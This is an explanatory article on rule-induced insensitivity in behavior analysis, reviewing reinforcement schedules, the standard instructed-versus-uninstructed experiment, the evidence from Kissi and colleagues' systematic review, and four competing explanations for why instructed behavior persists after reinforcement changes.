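# Why instructed behavior resists a change in reinforcement: the competing explanations

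## What is rule-induced insensitivity?

Rule-induced insensitivity is the tendency of people who were told how to earn a reward to keep following the instruction after the conditions for earning the reward have changed. People who learned to earn the same reward by trial and error are more likely to adjust. The effect is studied in behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that explains what people and animals do by the past consequences of similar behavior. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which students work for points. The US Army funded some of the early research because it wanted training that would keep soldiers adaptable. Clinical psychologists later treated the effect as central to addiction and depression, but *The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of the experiments, found no study of adults that could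 test that claim.

### Reinforcement and its schedules

Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence makes the response before it more likely to recur. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. In studies with adult humans, the consequence is usually points. Kissi and colleagues' review covered 21 studies, of which 18 used points, and in ten of those participants could often exchange them for money.

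A contingency is the relation between a response and its consequence, such as "one point for every tenth press". It can hold even if no one has put it into words. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the example of an old family doctor who had become a skillful diagnostician through years of practice but could not always explain to younger doctors how he reached his diagnoses.

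Shaping establishes a response without instructions, by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. An experimenter might give a point each time a person's hand comes within 20 centimeters of a key, then only when it comes within 5, then only when it touches the key, and finally only when it presses the key fully. Extinction is a period in which responses no longer earn anything. A person who had been pressing 60 times a minute for points might slow to 20, then to 5, and then stop.

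Schedules of reinforcement are the rules by which responses earn rewards, and they cover the cases between rewarding every press and rewarding none. A ratio schedule bases rewards on the number of responses. On a fixed-ratio 10 schedule, every tenth press earns a point, so 60 presses a minute earn 6 points and 120 earn 12. A variable-ratio 10 schedule gives a point after ten presses on average, sometimes after 3 and sometimes after 17. A random-ratio 10 schedule does much the same by giving each press a one-in-ten chance of earning a point.

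An interval schedule reinforces the first response after some time has passed. The interval can be fixed, variable or random. On a fixed-interval 15-second schedule, a point becomes available 15 seconds after the last one, and the next press collects it. The most anyone can earn is 4 points a minute, and pressing 60 times a minute earns about as many as pressing 120 times. Faster pressing therefore earns more points on a ratio schedule, but almost no more on an interval schedule once the person is pressing at a modest speed.

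Under a DRL (differential reinforcement of low rates) requirement, a response can earn a reward only if it follows a minimum pause. The pause is timed from any preceding response, as Blackman explains in *Schedules of reinforcement (cont.)*, so pressing too early restarts it. With a 5-second requirement, someone who presses every 6 seconds earns 10 points a minute, while someone who presses every second earns none. An experimenter can also add a DRL requirement to another schedule, so that a press made after the pause has only, say, a one-in-four chance of earning a point.

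### The blacksmith and his apprentice

People often do something complicated correctly the first time because somebody told them how, which shaping cannot explain. Skinner therefore distinguished contingency-shaped behavior, which takes its form from its own consequences, from rule-governed behavior, which is under the control of a verbal statement. *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire* (Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with nearly the same task. A rat may learn to wait a minute after its last food before pressing the lever, because earlier presses never brought any. A person can wait the minute from the start, because the experimenter said that pressing the key would earn a reward after a minute.

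A rule, or instruction, is a verbal statement of what to do, and it may also state the consequences. It is accurate if it matches the reinforcement schedule now in force, so an accurate rule can become inaccurate when the schedule changes.

Skinner's best-known illustration is a verse that blacksmiths' apprentices once used for working the bellows: "Up high, down low, / Up quick, down slow". A smith learns to pump this way from its effect on the coals. An apprentice who recites the verse pumps the same way and, Skinner noted, can do so without ever seeing the fire. While the fire burns normally, an onlooker would have trouble telling which of the two is responding to the coals and which to the verse.

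In *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*, the report of the Army-funded research, Shimoff and Matthews (1980) extended the story by supposing that the fire goes out. The smith stops pumping and relights it. The apprentice, who may be in another room, might keep pumping as hard as before and would change his strokes only if the smith gave him new instructions.

When a rule and a schedule call for the same behavior, observing that behavior cannot show which one controls it. Slow, careful pressing on a schedule that rewards slowness had looked like a sign that the schedule was in control, but an instruction to press slowly produces it just as well. Control can even pass from a rule to its consequences without a visible change in behavior. Skinner imagined a man who never postpones work, at first because he learned a proverb about procrastination, and years later because he finds that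 work done today is not waiting for him tomorrow. Shimoff and Matthews concluded that only a change in the contingency can show how much the rule and the consequences each contribute.

The effect of the change has to be detectable. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), which first charted responding under each schedule, Ferster and Skinner needed steady responding before a change to judge its effect, and they judged steadiness by eye, without statistics. A single change also tests only one kind of sensitivity. Shimoff and Matthews object to calling a person "insensitive", as though it were a trait. They cite an experiment in which people's overall speed hardly varied with the rate at which they earned points, but the way they divided their presses between two options did.

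### The standard experiment

Insensitivity, in this literature, means a failure of behavior to change in the appropriate way when the contingency changes. Kissi and colleagues describe the usual way of looking for it with a simple case:

1. The experimenter divides the participants into two groups and gives both the same task, which is to press the spacebar for points when a green square is on the screen.
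2. Fast pressing earns points. The experimenter says so to one group and leaves the other to find out.
3. About halfway through, the schedule changes so that only slow pressing earns points. Usually nobody mentions this: of the nine studies in the review that specified whether they announced the change, seven had not.
4. The experimenter compares the two groups' responses after the change. If the instructed group earns fewer points, that counts as rule-induced insensitivity.

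Suppose that participants earn a point for every tenth press during the first ten minutes, and that for the next ten minutes they earn a point only when they press after a pause of at least 5 seconds.

| Invented example | Instructed group | Uninstructed group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes 1–10: every tenth press pays | 120 presses a minute throughout: 120 points | 60 a minute for 4 minutes, then 120 a minute for 6: 24 + 72 = 96 points |
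| Minutes 11–20: only a press after 5 seconds' pause pays | 120 presses a minute throughout: 0 points | Fast for 2 minutes, uneven for 2 (4 points a minute), then one press every 6 seconds for 6: 0 + 8 + 60 = 68 points |
| Total | 120 points | 164 points |

The instruction gained participants 24 points in the first half and lost them 68 in the second. A stalled counter doesn't show participants what to do instead, though their persistence looks even stranger given that they saw their earnings fall from 12 points a minute to none. To discover that slow pressing now earns points, a participant must at least once wait 5 seconds before pressing, which the instruction to press fast rules out. Behavior analysts say that behavior contacts the new schedule when it produces the consequences that distinguish that schedule from the old one. A participant who keeps pressing fast stops earning points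 at once and may never discover the new way to earn them.

The experiment can also run in the other direction, so that participants who keep responding as before see no drop in their earnings. Shimoff and Matthews had students press a telegraph key under a 4-second DRL requirement, with a one-in-four chance of a point for each press that met it, and later cut the requirement to 1 second. A student who pressed every 5 seconds would have earned about 3 points a minute both before and after the change. Pressing just over a second apart would now have earned nearly 15, but nothing on the counter showed this.

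Other experiments use the same logic with different tasks. In *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) had people move a light through a matrix by pressing buttons, on a schedule that alternated between a fixed ratio of 18 presses and a 6-second DRL requirement. *Derived Insensitivity* swapped a schedule that delivered reinforcers quickly and one that delivered them slowly without telling the participants, and those who had received no rule adapted faster. Some tasks don't involve pressing speed. In one that Kissi and colleagues describe, participants first earn points by picking the image most like a sample, and later by picking the one least like it.

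All of these designs use the uninstructed group to represent behavior without rules, but none of the eleven reviewed studies with such a group checked whether its members were following rules of their own.

"Appropriate" also needs some care. According to *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility* (2025), researchers who compare response rates across schedules use "sensitivity" for changes in responding that maximize rewards. That definition fits the invented example, where the sensible thing to do is plain. It fits less well in another of Shimoff and Matthews's experiments, in which they removed a 3-second DRL requirement from an interval schedule. Pressing faster could hardly raise anyone's earnings, but 6 of the 11 students they had taught by shaping sped up anyway. This is strong evidence that the contingency controlled the students' pressing,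 as Shimoff and Matthews concluded, even though the change was not maximizing.

### Two sets of consequences

The table omits the consequences of following instructions. An instructed participant who presses fast is both pressing a key and doing as the experimenter said, and each can have consequences. Shimoff and Matthews distinguish the contingencies intrinsic to a task, which hold wherever someone performs it, from those added by the training setting, where the main aim is compliance. Trainers add them because instructions help when a task is too complex to learn by trial and error (assembling a weapon), when mistakes are dangerous (driving), or when the task offers the trainee no worthwhile reward. Their example of the last is military protocol, which matters a great deal to the army but perhaps not at all to the recruit.

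Skinner similarly divided rules into advice and commands. "Go west, young man" is advice if the rewards of going west are just what the young man finds there. It is a command if the speaker has arranged some of the consequences, as an official with orders to relocate people might. Later writers turned this into a distinction between pliance, which is rule-following maintained by social consequences for obeying, and tracking, which is rule-following maintained by the outcome the rule describes. Ruiz and colleagues argue that tracking should adjust more readily when the outcome changes, whereas a participant who worries about disappointing the experimenter may carry on without ever encountering the change. Pliance and tracking can look the same from the outside. Ruiz and colleagues concede that it is very difficult to induce one or the other on purpose in a laboratory, because which one occurs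 depends on the person's past experience.

In the standard experiment, then, "insensitive" may be the wrong word for some participants. If a participant cares more about following the experimenter's instructions than about earning 10 points a minute, fast pressing is sensitive to consequences, just not to the points on the counter. It is hard to judge from the published studies how often this happens, because of the 21 that Kissi and colleagues reviewed, only one described the experimenter and only seven reported whether the experimenter was present.

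### What an explanation has to cover

In their experiment with the 4-second requirement, Shimoff and Matthews shaped the key-pressing of six students and instructed eight others to press slowly. After the requirement fell to 1 second, four of the six shaped students sped up substantially within ten minutes. Five of the eight instructed students did not speed up at all, and the other three did so later than the shaped ones had. With only fourteen people, the proportions mean little, but responses varied within both groups, and two shaped students kept pressing slowly just as most of the instructed ones did.

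Persistence also weakens or fails to appear under some conditions. In a further experiment, Shimoff and Matthews told three students that their task was to solve the problem of how to earn the most points, then switched the requirement back and forth between 4 seconds and 1 second. Two of the three sped up almost immediately each time the requirement dropped. There was no comparison group, and Shimoff and Matthews call the result tentative. People also follow a rule less reliably when it is wrong from the beginning. When Fox and Kyonka (2017), in *Searching for the variables that control human rule-governed "insensitivity"*, gave people an inaccurate first rule, only about half behaved in line with it. Kissi and colleagues mention other conditions that may reduce the effect, including the experimenter's absence and a greater reward for abandoning the rule than for following it.

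An explanation must account for why instructed behavior persists after reinforcement changes, why some people persist while others in the same conditions do not, and under what conditions persistence ends. Four explanations have support in the literature. One is that instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences, so people keep following the rule whatever it earns. Another is that following the rule keeps people from encountering the change or makes it hard to notice. A third is that people persist because they have been rewarded for years for following instructions and penalized for not following them. A fourth is that participants may be doing what they think the experimenter wants.

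## How well established is the effect?

All four explanations assume that instructed people adjust less well to a new schedule than uninstructed people do. The best evidence for this is a systematic review by Kissi and colleagues, who tried to collect every suitable experiment on adults. Eleven experiments could be used to compare instructed and uninstructed participants, and all eleven showed the effect. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because of how the reviewers counted and partly because nobody knows what the uninstructed participants were telling themselves.

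### Eleven out of eleven

Kissi and colleagues searched four databases in 2017 and asked specialists for anything they had missed, which gave them 1,464 records. They discarded 1,044 as off topic, 207 that were not peer-reviewed journal articles, 123 that were not in English, and 72 for other reasons. The remaining 18 articles contained 21 usable studies, averaging 58 participants each. One study concerned people with symptoms of depression. Of the other 20, only 11 had an uninstructed comparison group.

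The reviewers combined the 11 studies by vote counting because some of them reported neither effect sizes nor the figures for calculating them. Each study gets one vote, which is positive if the result goes the predicted way and negative if it goes the other way. The method's weakness is that it ignores how large an effect is and how many people took part. Suppose that after the schedule changed, uninstructed participants earned 100 points in each of two experiments, while instructed participants earned 95 in one and 10 in the other. Each experiment would get one positive vote.

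The standard for a positive vote was also lenient. Kissi and colleagues counted behavior as following the old rule if it did so on at least a few trials after the change, but as following the new contingency only if it did so on every trial. A group that responded in the new way on 95 trials out of 100 could still count as insensitive. The reviewers acknowledge that a different standard might have produced different findings.

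They were also surprised that every vote was positive. Even a real effect usually fails to appear in some studies, so a perfect record can mean that journals published the successes and rejected the failures. The lenient standard could also explain the record without such selection, because a negative vote is hard to get if a few old-style responses are enough for a positive one. Either way, the unanimity adds little to the case for the effect.

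Kissi and colleagues provide a better guide by calculating the size of the effect across the six studies with enough statistical detail, which had 377 participants in total. The instructed groups adapted worse than the uninstructed groups by 0.76 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.12). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average instructed participant adapted worse than about 78% of the uninstructed ones, or about 66% at the bottom of the interval. This is a large difference for a psychology experiment, but publication bias could have inflated it, and six studies are too few to test for that reliably.

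The review also leaves out much of the field. Kissi and colleagues required at least ten participants in each condition, which excluded 41 articles, more than twice as many as they kept. They set this rule because one unusual person can produce the whole result in a group of four or five. But many behavior analysts use few participants on purpose. They take each person through several conditions, often over many sessions, and check whether that person's behavior changes each time the conditions do. Shimoff and Matthews's comparison of eight instructed and six shaped students would have failed the rule on size alone. The review did not count the results of the 41 excluded articles, which might strengthen or weaken the case for the effect.

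### Rules that nobody gave

A student who receives no instructions about how to earn points may notice that she gets more when she presses faster. She may well think "press fast", and from then on she is following a rule just as much as a student who read it on the wall. None of the eleven studies checked for this, so Kissi and colleagues warn that some participants in the uninstructed groups may not belong there. They cite earlier work in which people without instructions rarely showed behavior that consequences alone had shaped. The instructed groups were also imperfect, because participants seldom followed the rule all the time, and the reviewers could not tell whether the departures were mistakes or deliberate attempts to find out what else would earn points.

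Some experiments suggest that people without instructions can be as unresponsive to a schedule as people with them. The background is a 1977 experiment by Matthews, Shimoff and two colleagues, which Shimoff and Matthews describe in their Army report. Students worked in pairs. One student earned points on a variable-ratio schedule, and each time that student earned one, the partner's next press earned one too. This put the partner on a variable-interval schedule that gave points about as often, but only the first student could earn more by pressing faster. Students on the ratio schedule pressed considerably faster than their partners when the experimenters had shaped the pressing, but there was no systematic difference when the experimenters had only demonstrated how to press, without a spoken instruction.

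This looked like a clean separation between instructed and uninstructed behavior. In the fourth experiment of the Army report, Shimoff and Matthews tested for the same sensitivity with a quicker method that did not require pairs. Each student had two buttons that worked in alternating 60-second periods, and a light showed which one was on. Each press of the left button had a one-in-twenty chance of earning a point. On the right button, a random-interval schedule made a point available every 20 seconds on average. A student sensitive to the difference would press faster on the left.

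None of the three instructed students did so over four sessions, but neither did most of the seven students whose pressing the experimenters had shaped:

- Two pressed faster on the left button, one of them within the first session and the other only in the third.
- One showed some sign of a difference after 40 minutes in which the right button paid nothing, and then could not come back for more sessions.
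- Three pressed both buttons at similar speeds. For one of these, the experimenters inserted periods without points to pull the two speeds apart, but it did not work.
- One pressed relatively slowly on the left and fast on the right, which is the wrong way round.

Two students did press faster on the left, so Shimoff and Matthews overstate the result when they write that there was no evidence of sensitivity even after shaping. The failures are still puzzling, because this task should have been easier than the one in 1977. Lights signaled when the schedule had changed, and each student could compare the two schedules directly.

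Shimoff and Matthews's best guess was that the students had instructed themselves, but they call this speculative because they had no record of what the students were thinking. A student who had concluded "keep pressing" would press both buttons at the same speed. In their next experiment, they asked students to write down what they thought earned points. One student whose pressing they had shaped wrote about irrelevant things, such as the position of the earphones, and pressed at similar speeds on both schedules. This shows that an uninstructed person can hold a mistaken theory of the task, though asking for guesses may have encouraged the student to form one.

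Self-made rules can also produce behavior that seems to match the schedule. Shimoff, Matthews and Catania (1986), in *Human Operant Performance*, studied students whose pressing appeared to be controlled by the contingencies. Closer testing gave results that animals do not usually show on the same schedules. One student came to press faster on an interval schedule when it was the one that delivered reinforcers less often. Shimoff and colleagues concluded that the pressing had plausibly been rule-governed, and they used the word "pseudosensitivity" in their title. The study is one of the eleven in Kissi and colleagues' count.

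If people's own rules interfere with their response to a schedule, preventing them from forming rules should improve that response. Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, had students press a space bar for points while half of them counted backwards aloud in sevens from a five-digit number. He told the students that they might sometimes need to press quickly and sometimes slowly, but not when.

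In one of his three experiments, 40 students alternated between a random-ratio schedule and an interval schedule that copied its reward timing. The students who were counting pressed faster on the ratio schedule, as animals do. The others pressed at about the same speed on both, much like the students in 1977 who had seen a demonstration. In another experiment, rewards became available every 30, 60 or 120 seconds on average. The counting students pressed more slowly when rewards were rarer, again as animals do, while the others showed no such trend.

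These results fit the idea that self-made rules interfere, but counting backwards both interrupts inner speech and takes up attention that students could otherwise use to track how their earnings vary with their speed. Reed gives attention more weight than rules. He points out that if each student had been following a private rule, the students who were not counting should have behaved idiosyncratically, but their pressing partly followed the chance that a press would be reinforced. He also suggests that counting may have worked as a second source of reinforcement, since students who counted well avoided a reprimand. Pigeons behave more like rats when they have a second source of reinforcement. Reed's experiments don't measure persistence, because he did not change a schedule unannounced after people had settled into it.

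### Sensitive compared with what?

Reed's title calls pressing with the counting task "schedule-consistent" because it resembled the pressing of animals. Judged by the payoffs, it can look worse than pressing without the task. In his first experiment, every press cost 1 point and every reward was worth 60, so a press had an average net gain of 5 points on the random-ratio 10 schedule, 1 point on random-ratio 30 and nothing on random-ratio 60. Students who were not counting pressed faster on the schedules with higher payoffs. Students who were counting pressed fastest on random-ratio 30, although a press gained five times as much on random-ratio 10.

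Madden, Chase and Joyce (1998), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity in the Human-Operant Literature*, argued that researchers use "sensitivity" for two kinds of comparison, one between species and one between the same individual's behavior under different schedules. Suppose a rat presses a lever 60 times a minute on a ratio schedule and 20 times a minute on an interval schedule, while a student presses a key 100 and 70 times. The student looks insensitive next to the rat. But if the student slows from 100 to 70 every time the schedule changes, and speeds up again every time it changes back, the schedule is controlling the student's behavior. Madden and colleagues equate sensitivity with experimental control, so they think comparisons within one individual demonstrate it best.

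Their argument also creates a problem for the eleven votes, since every study in Kissi and colleagues' review drew its conclusions by comparing groups of people after a change. Suppose a new schedule rewards slow pressing, and uninstructed participants slow from 120 presses a minute to 10 while instructed participants slow from 120 to 60. The instructed group earns less and counts as insensitive, even though it has halved its pressing rate. To find out whether instructed people respond to the change at all, an experimenter has to follow each of them through it, preferably several times. Researchers who work with small samples tend to do this, so the review's rule on sample size excluded many of the studies best suited to answering the question.

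There is no agreed measure either. According to Kissi and colleagues, some studies recorded response rate, some accuracy, and some response time. Each researcher also decides how closely behavior has to match the contingency to count as sensitive to it.

#### Are people less sensitive than other animals?

On a fixed-interval schedule, animals typically pause after each reward and then respond faster as the next one approaches, whereas many people press fast throughout. Shimoff and Matthews cite a 1969 study in which Weiner found that people's response rates did not change when he replaced a schedule of one reward per 40 responses with fixed intervals of 10 seconds to 10 minutes. Experimenters usually instruct people but train animals by shaping, so Shimoff and Matthews attribute at least some of the differences between species to the training method.

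Researchers can also compare species by their choices. An experimenter offers two options at once, each on its own variable-interval schedule, and observes how the subject divides its responses. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* explains the usual finding, the matching law: if one option provides 75% of the rewards, it attracts about 70–75% of the responses. The sensitivity of these choices is the number *a* in the equation

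log(B₁/B₂) = *a* · log(R₁/R₂) + log *b*

where B₁ and B₂ are the responses to each option, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards from each, and *b* captures any constant preference for one side. If there is no such preference and the rewards are split three to one, a subject with *a* = 1 makes 75% of its responses to the richer option. With *a* = 0.5 the share is 63%, and with *a* = 0 it is 50%, however the rewards are split.

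Kollins, Newland and Critchfield (1997), in *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, reanalyzed 311 data sets from 25 studies of this type. They confirmed that people often divide their responses differently than the programmed rewards predict. But they attributed much of the gap between people and animals to the studies' methods, and judged an explanation based on a break between species "not tenable".

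Derenne and Baron argued in 1999 that the review was a meta-analysis and that meta-analysis is inappropriate for studies of single subjects. Kollins, Newland and Critchfield replied in *Quantitative integration of single-subject studies* that their technique bore little resemblance to modern meta-analysis, and that the best way to challenge a finding is with new data. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether to pool such studies, and it did not produce a case for a separate human learning process. Madden and colleagues also thought it premature to conclude that different processes control human and animal behavior.

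Even if people were less sensitive than rats, that would not explain rule-induced insensitivity, in which instructed people adapt worse than uninstructed people. Also, *a* measures how someone divides responses between two options, not whether they abandon an instruction that has stopped working.

### A difference without a settled cause

The evidence still supports an average difference between instructed and uninstructed groups. Publication bias may have exaggerated it, but it has appeared with several tasks, and small experiments outside the review, such as Shimoff and Matthews's, had results in the same direction.

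The usual interpretation is that rules controlled the instructed group's behavior and consequences controlled the uninstructed group's. Kissi and colleagues tentatively suggest that both groups responded to a mixture of rules and consequences, and that the instructed group relied more on its rule. Another possibility is that both groups had similar rules, and the uninstructed group adapted faster because it revised its rules faster. Someone who has worked out "press fast" from a few minutes of trial and error has reason to reconsider when the points stop, while someone who heard it from the experimenter may assume that the experimenter knows better. If so, the experiments would be measuring the influence of the rule's source rather than a difference between following rules and responding to consequences.

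All four explanations predict that instructed groups will adapt more slowly, so finding that they do doesn't favor any one explanation. Self-made rules pose the biggest problem for the claim that instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences. If uninstructed people instruct themselves, they should often persist too. Some do, but on average they persist less, so the claim's defenders must explain why an experimenter's rule would control behavior more strongly than a rule the participant made up.

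## Do instructions take behavior out of the control of its consequences?

Instructed people may persist because the points have stopped affecting how they press. This is the strongest of the four explanations, because the other three leave the points with some influence. The case for a genuine loss of control is an argument by elimination:

1. Before the change, instructed and uninstructed people behave alike.
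2. After the change, only the instructed people persist.
3. The instructed people met the change, could detect it and had no other reason to persist.
4. Therefore the consequences no longer control their behavior.

Step 1 is often false, because instructed people tend to do better at first. In *The Effects of Verbal Consequences for Rule-Following on Sensitivity to Programmed Contingencies*, Haas (1991) reviewed experiments that alternated two or more schedules. Uninstructed people often pressed at about the same speed throughout, while people who had been told what each schedule required readily changed speed. Step 2 is true only on average. In Shimoff and Matthews's experiments, some students whose behavior had been shaped persisted, and Reed notes that many studies have found college students fairly insensitive to differences between schedules.

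Step 3 matters most because all three rival explanations are objections to it. A participant may not have encountered the new way to earn points, or may be unable to tell that anything has changed. A participant who has learned that obedience is rewarded, or who wants to please the experimenter, has a reason besides the points to keep following the instructions. Supporters of these explanations can agree that instructed people persist and still deny that the points have lost their influence.

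The explanations also differ over what should end the persistence. If the points no longer influence behavior, raising their value or making the change more obvious should not help. The rival explanations imply that people will adjust once the particular obstacle is gone. Kissi and colleagues list a greater reward for abandoning the rule among the conditions that may reduce the effect, which would be odd if instructions made people indifferent to rewards.

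### Instructions that contradict the schedule

The classic evidence that instructions can prevail over a reinforcement schedule is a 1966 experiment by Kaufman, Baron and Kopp. As Haas describes it, they gave different instructions to groups on the same schedule, and each group pressed as instructed rather than as expected from the schedule. People told to press at various speeds kept going for as long as two or three hours in extinction, with no reinforcement.

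Podlesnik and Chase (2006) cite this experiment for the finding that people instructed on one schedule, such as a fixed ratio, often keep responding the same way after it changes to another, such as a variable interval. But the schedule did not change in the comparison between groups that Haas describes, so any instruction that didn't fit it was wrong from the start. Kissi and colleagues required a rule that was accurate at first, so they excluded experiments of that kind from their review. The result shows that instructions can keep a schedule from gaining control of behavior, but not that they can take away control the schedule already had.

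The hours of unrewarded pressing are also weaker evidence than they seem. In extinction, nothing a participant does earns points, so the only benefit of stopping is a rest. Someone who has agreed to spend the session in a small room with a key has little reason not to press it. The experiment shows that people will follow an instruction without points. To show that points could not have changed their behavior, Kaufman and colleagues would have needed to offer points for pressing differently and make sure participants knew about them.

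In *Uninstructed human responding*, Matthews, Shimoff and colleagues (1977) paired students to rule out another possible cause of differences in pressing speed, how often the points arrive. Suppose a student on a variable-ratio 40 schedule presses 120 times a minute and earns 3 points a minute. Her partner, on the interval schedule that her earnings create, also gets about 3. If she slows to 60 presses a minute, both drop to 1.5 points, but if her partner slows to 60, neither loses anything. The two students earn the same amount, so if students on the ratio schedule consistently press faster, the reason must be that faster pressing earns more for them and not for their partners.

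The shaped students did differ in this way, but those who had watched an experimenter demonstrate the key did not. The experimenters had not told these students how fast to press, so it is hard to say that they were following a rule about speed. Haas thinks that even minimal instructions can create a form of instructional control. Alternatively, these students may never have pressed in a way that would have revealed the difference. A student who always presses 120 times a minute always earns 3 points, so she doesn't learn that 60 presses would earn half as much, and her partner doesn't learn that 60 would earn just as much. Shaping may help by giving students more initial experience of pressing in different ways, since an experimenter can reward a closer approximation only if the student happens to produce one.

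Haas lists four kinds of change in reinforcement after which experiments have found that instructed people adjust less than uninstructed people. The changes differ in what people lose by persisting and in whether those who persist will see any sign of the change.

| After the change | Cost of carrying on as before | What the counter shows someone who carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing differently would earn no more | None | About the same earnings |
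| Pressing differently would earn far more | The extra points | About the same earnings |
| Pressing less would earn just as much | Effort | The same earnings |
| No press earns anything | Effort | Earnings stop |

The variety is good evidence that persistence doesn't depend on one peculiar schedule. But someone who keeps responding as before is certain to encounter the change only if the points stop altogether, so the best tests of step 3 are experiments that end in extinction.

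### Pressing that only looks sensitive

Instructed and uninstructed people can also behave alike for different reasons. In Shimoff and colleagues' study of "pseudosensitivity," students seemed to respond to the schedules. Their left button started on a random-ratio schedule and their right button on a random-interval schedule, and the experimenters repeatedly swapped the schedules. From time to time, the students completed sentences about how the buttons worked and earned points for accurate guesses. They consistently pressed faster on whichever button had the ratio schedule, even after the experimenters stopped giving feedback on the guesses.

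The experimenters then put both buttons on interval schedules for two of the students. Both students slowed down on both buttons, as an animal would. But when the experimenters withheld points for the first few presses on a button, the students pressed that button fast, although it was still on an interval schedule. Animals do not usually do this, but someone might if they were following a rule such as "if the first few presses earn no points, this is the button where points depend on the number of presses, so press fast."

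If the students did reason this way, they were watching their points closely, and missing a few was enough to change how fast they pressed. Their behavior was rule-governed and also depended on its consequences, because the rule was about the consequences. This is a problem for step 4, which assumes that control by a rule replaces control by the points. A rule such as "press fast" leaves out what to do if the points stop, and that omission may matter more than the fact that the participant is following a rule. According to Haas, Matthews, Catania and Shimoff found in 1985 that people who were given a description of the contingency were more sensitive to it than people who were told only what to do.

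Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, compared students with and without instructions more systematically. In two 32-minute sessions, 55 students worked on a schedule that alternated between a fixed ratio of 18 presses, which favors speed, and a 6-second DRL requirement, which favors waiting. The experimenters gave some students no instructions about speed and told others to press slowly, to press rapidly, or to do both. For students told only to press rapidly, the instruction was right for the ratio schedule and wrong for the DRL requirement. The third session was extinction.

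Extinction is easy to notice on these schedules. A student who presses twice a second on the ratio schedule is used to earning a point every nine seconds, and one who presses every seven seconds on the DRL schedule is used to earning a point with every press.

Students who had not adjusted their speed to the two schedules also adjusted little to extinction. Among those who had, the ones who adjusted to extinction were those whose instructions could not explain their change of speed. For example, a student who was told only to "press rapidly" but slowed down whenever slow pressing earned points must have learned to slow down without the experimenter's help. A student given instructions for both speeds could have pressed in the same way without learning anything from the points.

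Hayes and colleagues concluded that rule-governed behavior can look sensitive to a schedule and earn its rewards without ever becoming sensitive to it. In Skinner's story about the man and the proverb, the benefits of prompt work replace the rule as the control on the man's behavior after some years. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, 64 minutes of earning points by following accurate instructions did not produce that change.

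This is the best evidence for a genuine loss of control, because the students could hardly have failed to encounter the change. There is a difficulty with the comparison, though. The experimenters decided who received instructions, but the students themselves determined who adjusted to the two schedules. Uninstructed students who did so had already shown that they could learn from their points, whereas instructed students could do it just by following directions. Suppose that there are 20 students in each group, and that 8 in each pay close attention to their earnings:

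- **Uninstructed:** only the 8 attentive students work out when to press fast and when to wait, and all 8 stop pressing in extinction.
- **Instructed:** all 20 press correctly from the beginning, but only the 8 attentive students stop in extinction.

Among the students who looked sensitive at first, 100% of the uninstructed group and 40% of the instructed group would then stop pressing, even though the instructions had made no one less sensitive. The actual students partly resembled these invented ones. Haas reports that uninstructed people in this experiment often pressed at similar speeds on the two schedules, and students who did that adjusted little to extinction. An experimenter can avoid the problem by comparing everyone in each group, whatever they did before the change. Most evidence that instructed people adapt worse on average comes from such comparisons, so the problem weakens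 that claim less than it weakens the extinction test.

The loss was also far from universal. Haas, a coauthor of the experiment, reports that half of the instructed students slowed substantially when the fixed ratio gave way to extinction. The other half must have encountered the change, since their presses no longer produced reinforcers, but they may have had another reason to persist. The experimenter had told them how to press and had not withdrawn the instruction, and they would have earned nothing by disobeying it.

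### Is insensitivity part of the definition?

In *Uninstructed Human Responding*, Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) compared shaped and instructed students after relaxing a low-rate requirement. They described insensitivity as "a defining property of instructional control". Shimoff and Matthews had made a similar claim in their Army report a year earlier, that behavior is insensitive to its other consequences to the extent that instructions influence it.

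If instructional control is defined as persistence after the consequences change, it cannot explain that persistence. Suppose a student keeps pressing after the points stop. Saying that the instructions controlled her pressing doesn't explain why she continued if her continued pressing is the only evidence of that control. Haas makes the same objection, arguing that "insensitivity" describes an outcome and leaves open which contingencies give instructions their control over behavior.

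The standard test can introduce the same circularity even if no one states it as a definition. As Haas describes the test, researchers conclude that the contingencies controlled the behavior if it changes with the schedule, and that the rule controlled it if it doesn't. By this test, the half of Hayes and colleagues' instructed students who slowed in extinction were not under instructional control. Any student who adjusts is classed as controlled by the contingencies, so no result could count against the claim. If the claim is instead a prediction about people who receive instructions, those students are counterexamples.

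Kissi and colleagues also adopt a definition of the effect that includes its cause: "an insensitivity of behavior to other contingencies due to rule-following". Persistence therefore counts as an example of the effect only if a rule caused it. None of the eleven studies in their vote count could establish that, because the uninstructed participants may have had rules too.

The claim becomes testable if researchers measure instructional control separately, before the schedule changes, as Hayes and colleagues' design allows. Suppose a student told only to press slowly presses every seven seconds on the ratio schedule. She earns one point about every two minutes, when she could have earned one every nine seconds. She is giving up points to follow the instruction, and researchers can observe this before extinction begins. They could then predict that she will persist more in extinction than a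 student who ignored the same instruction, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. It roughly fits Hayes and colleagues' finding that students who were insensitive earlier were also insensitive in extinction. Even so, a successful prediction would show only that the student is consistent and would leave unexplained why she values the instruction more than the points.

Researchers can also define instructed behavior as the behavior of people who have received instructions. The claim that it persists more is then an empirical generalization, and on average it seems to be true. But this greater persistence is the effect the four explanations are supposed to explain.

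### A permanent loss or a delay?

"No longer control" in step 4 could mean that the consequences will never control the behavior again, or that they will take longer to do so than without the instruction. Experiments that follow people for only one session after the change cannot show which is true. An instructed student who is still pressing fast after half an hour might have stopped after an hour.

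Shimoff and Matthews thought that instructed behavior would probably become sensitive to the new contingencies eventually if it made contact with them, but might never do so if the instructions prevented contact. The prospect of permanent insensitivity therefore arises where contact is missing, and lack of contact can explain it without assuming that the consequences have lost their power. Shimoff and Matthews also believed they had found, in their low-rate experiments, insensitivity that continued for a while after contact. Lack of contact can't explain that finding, which is evidence that sensitivity was delayed.

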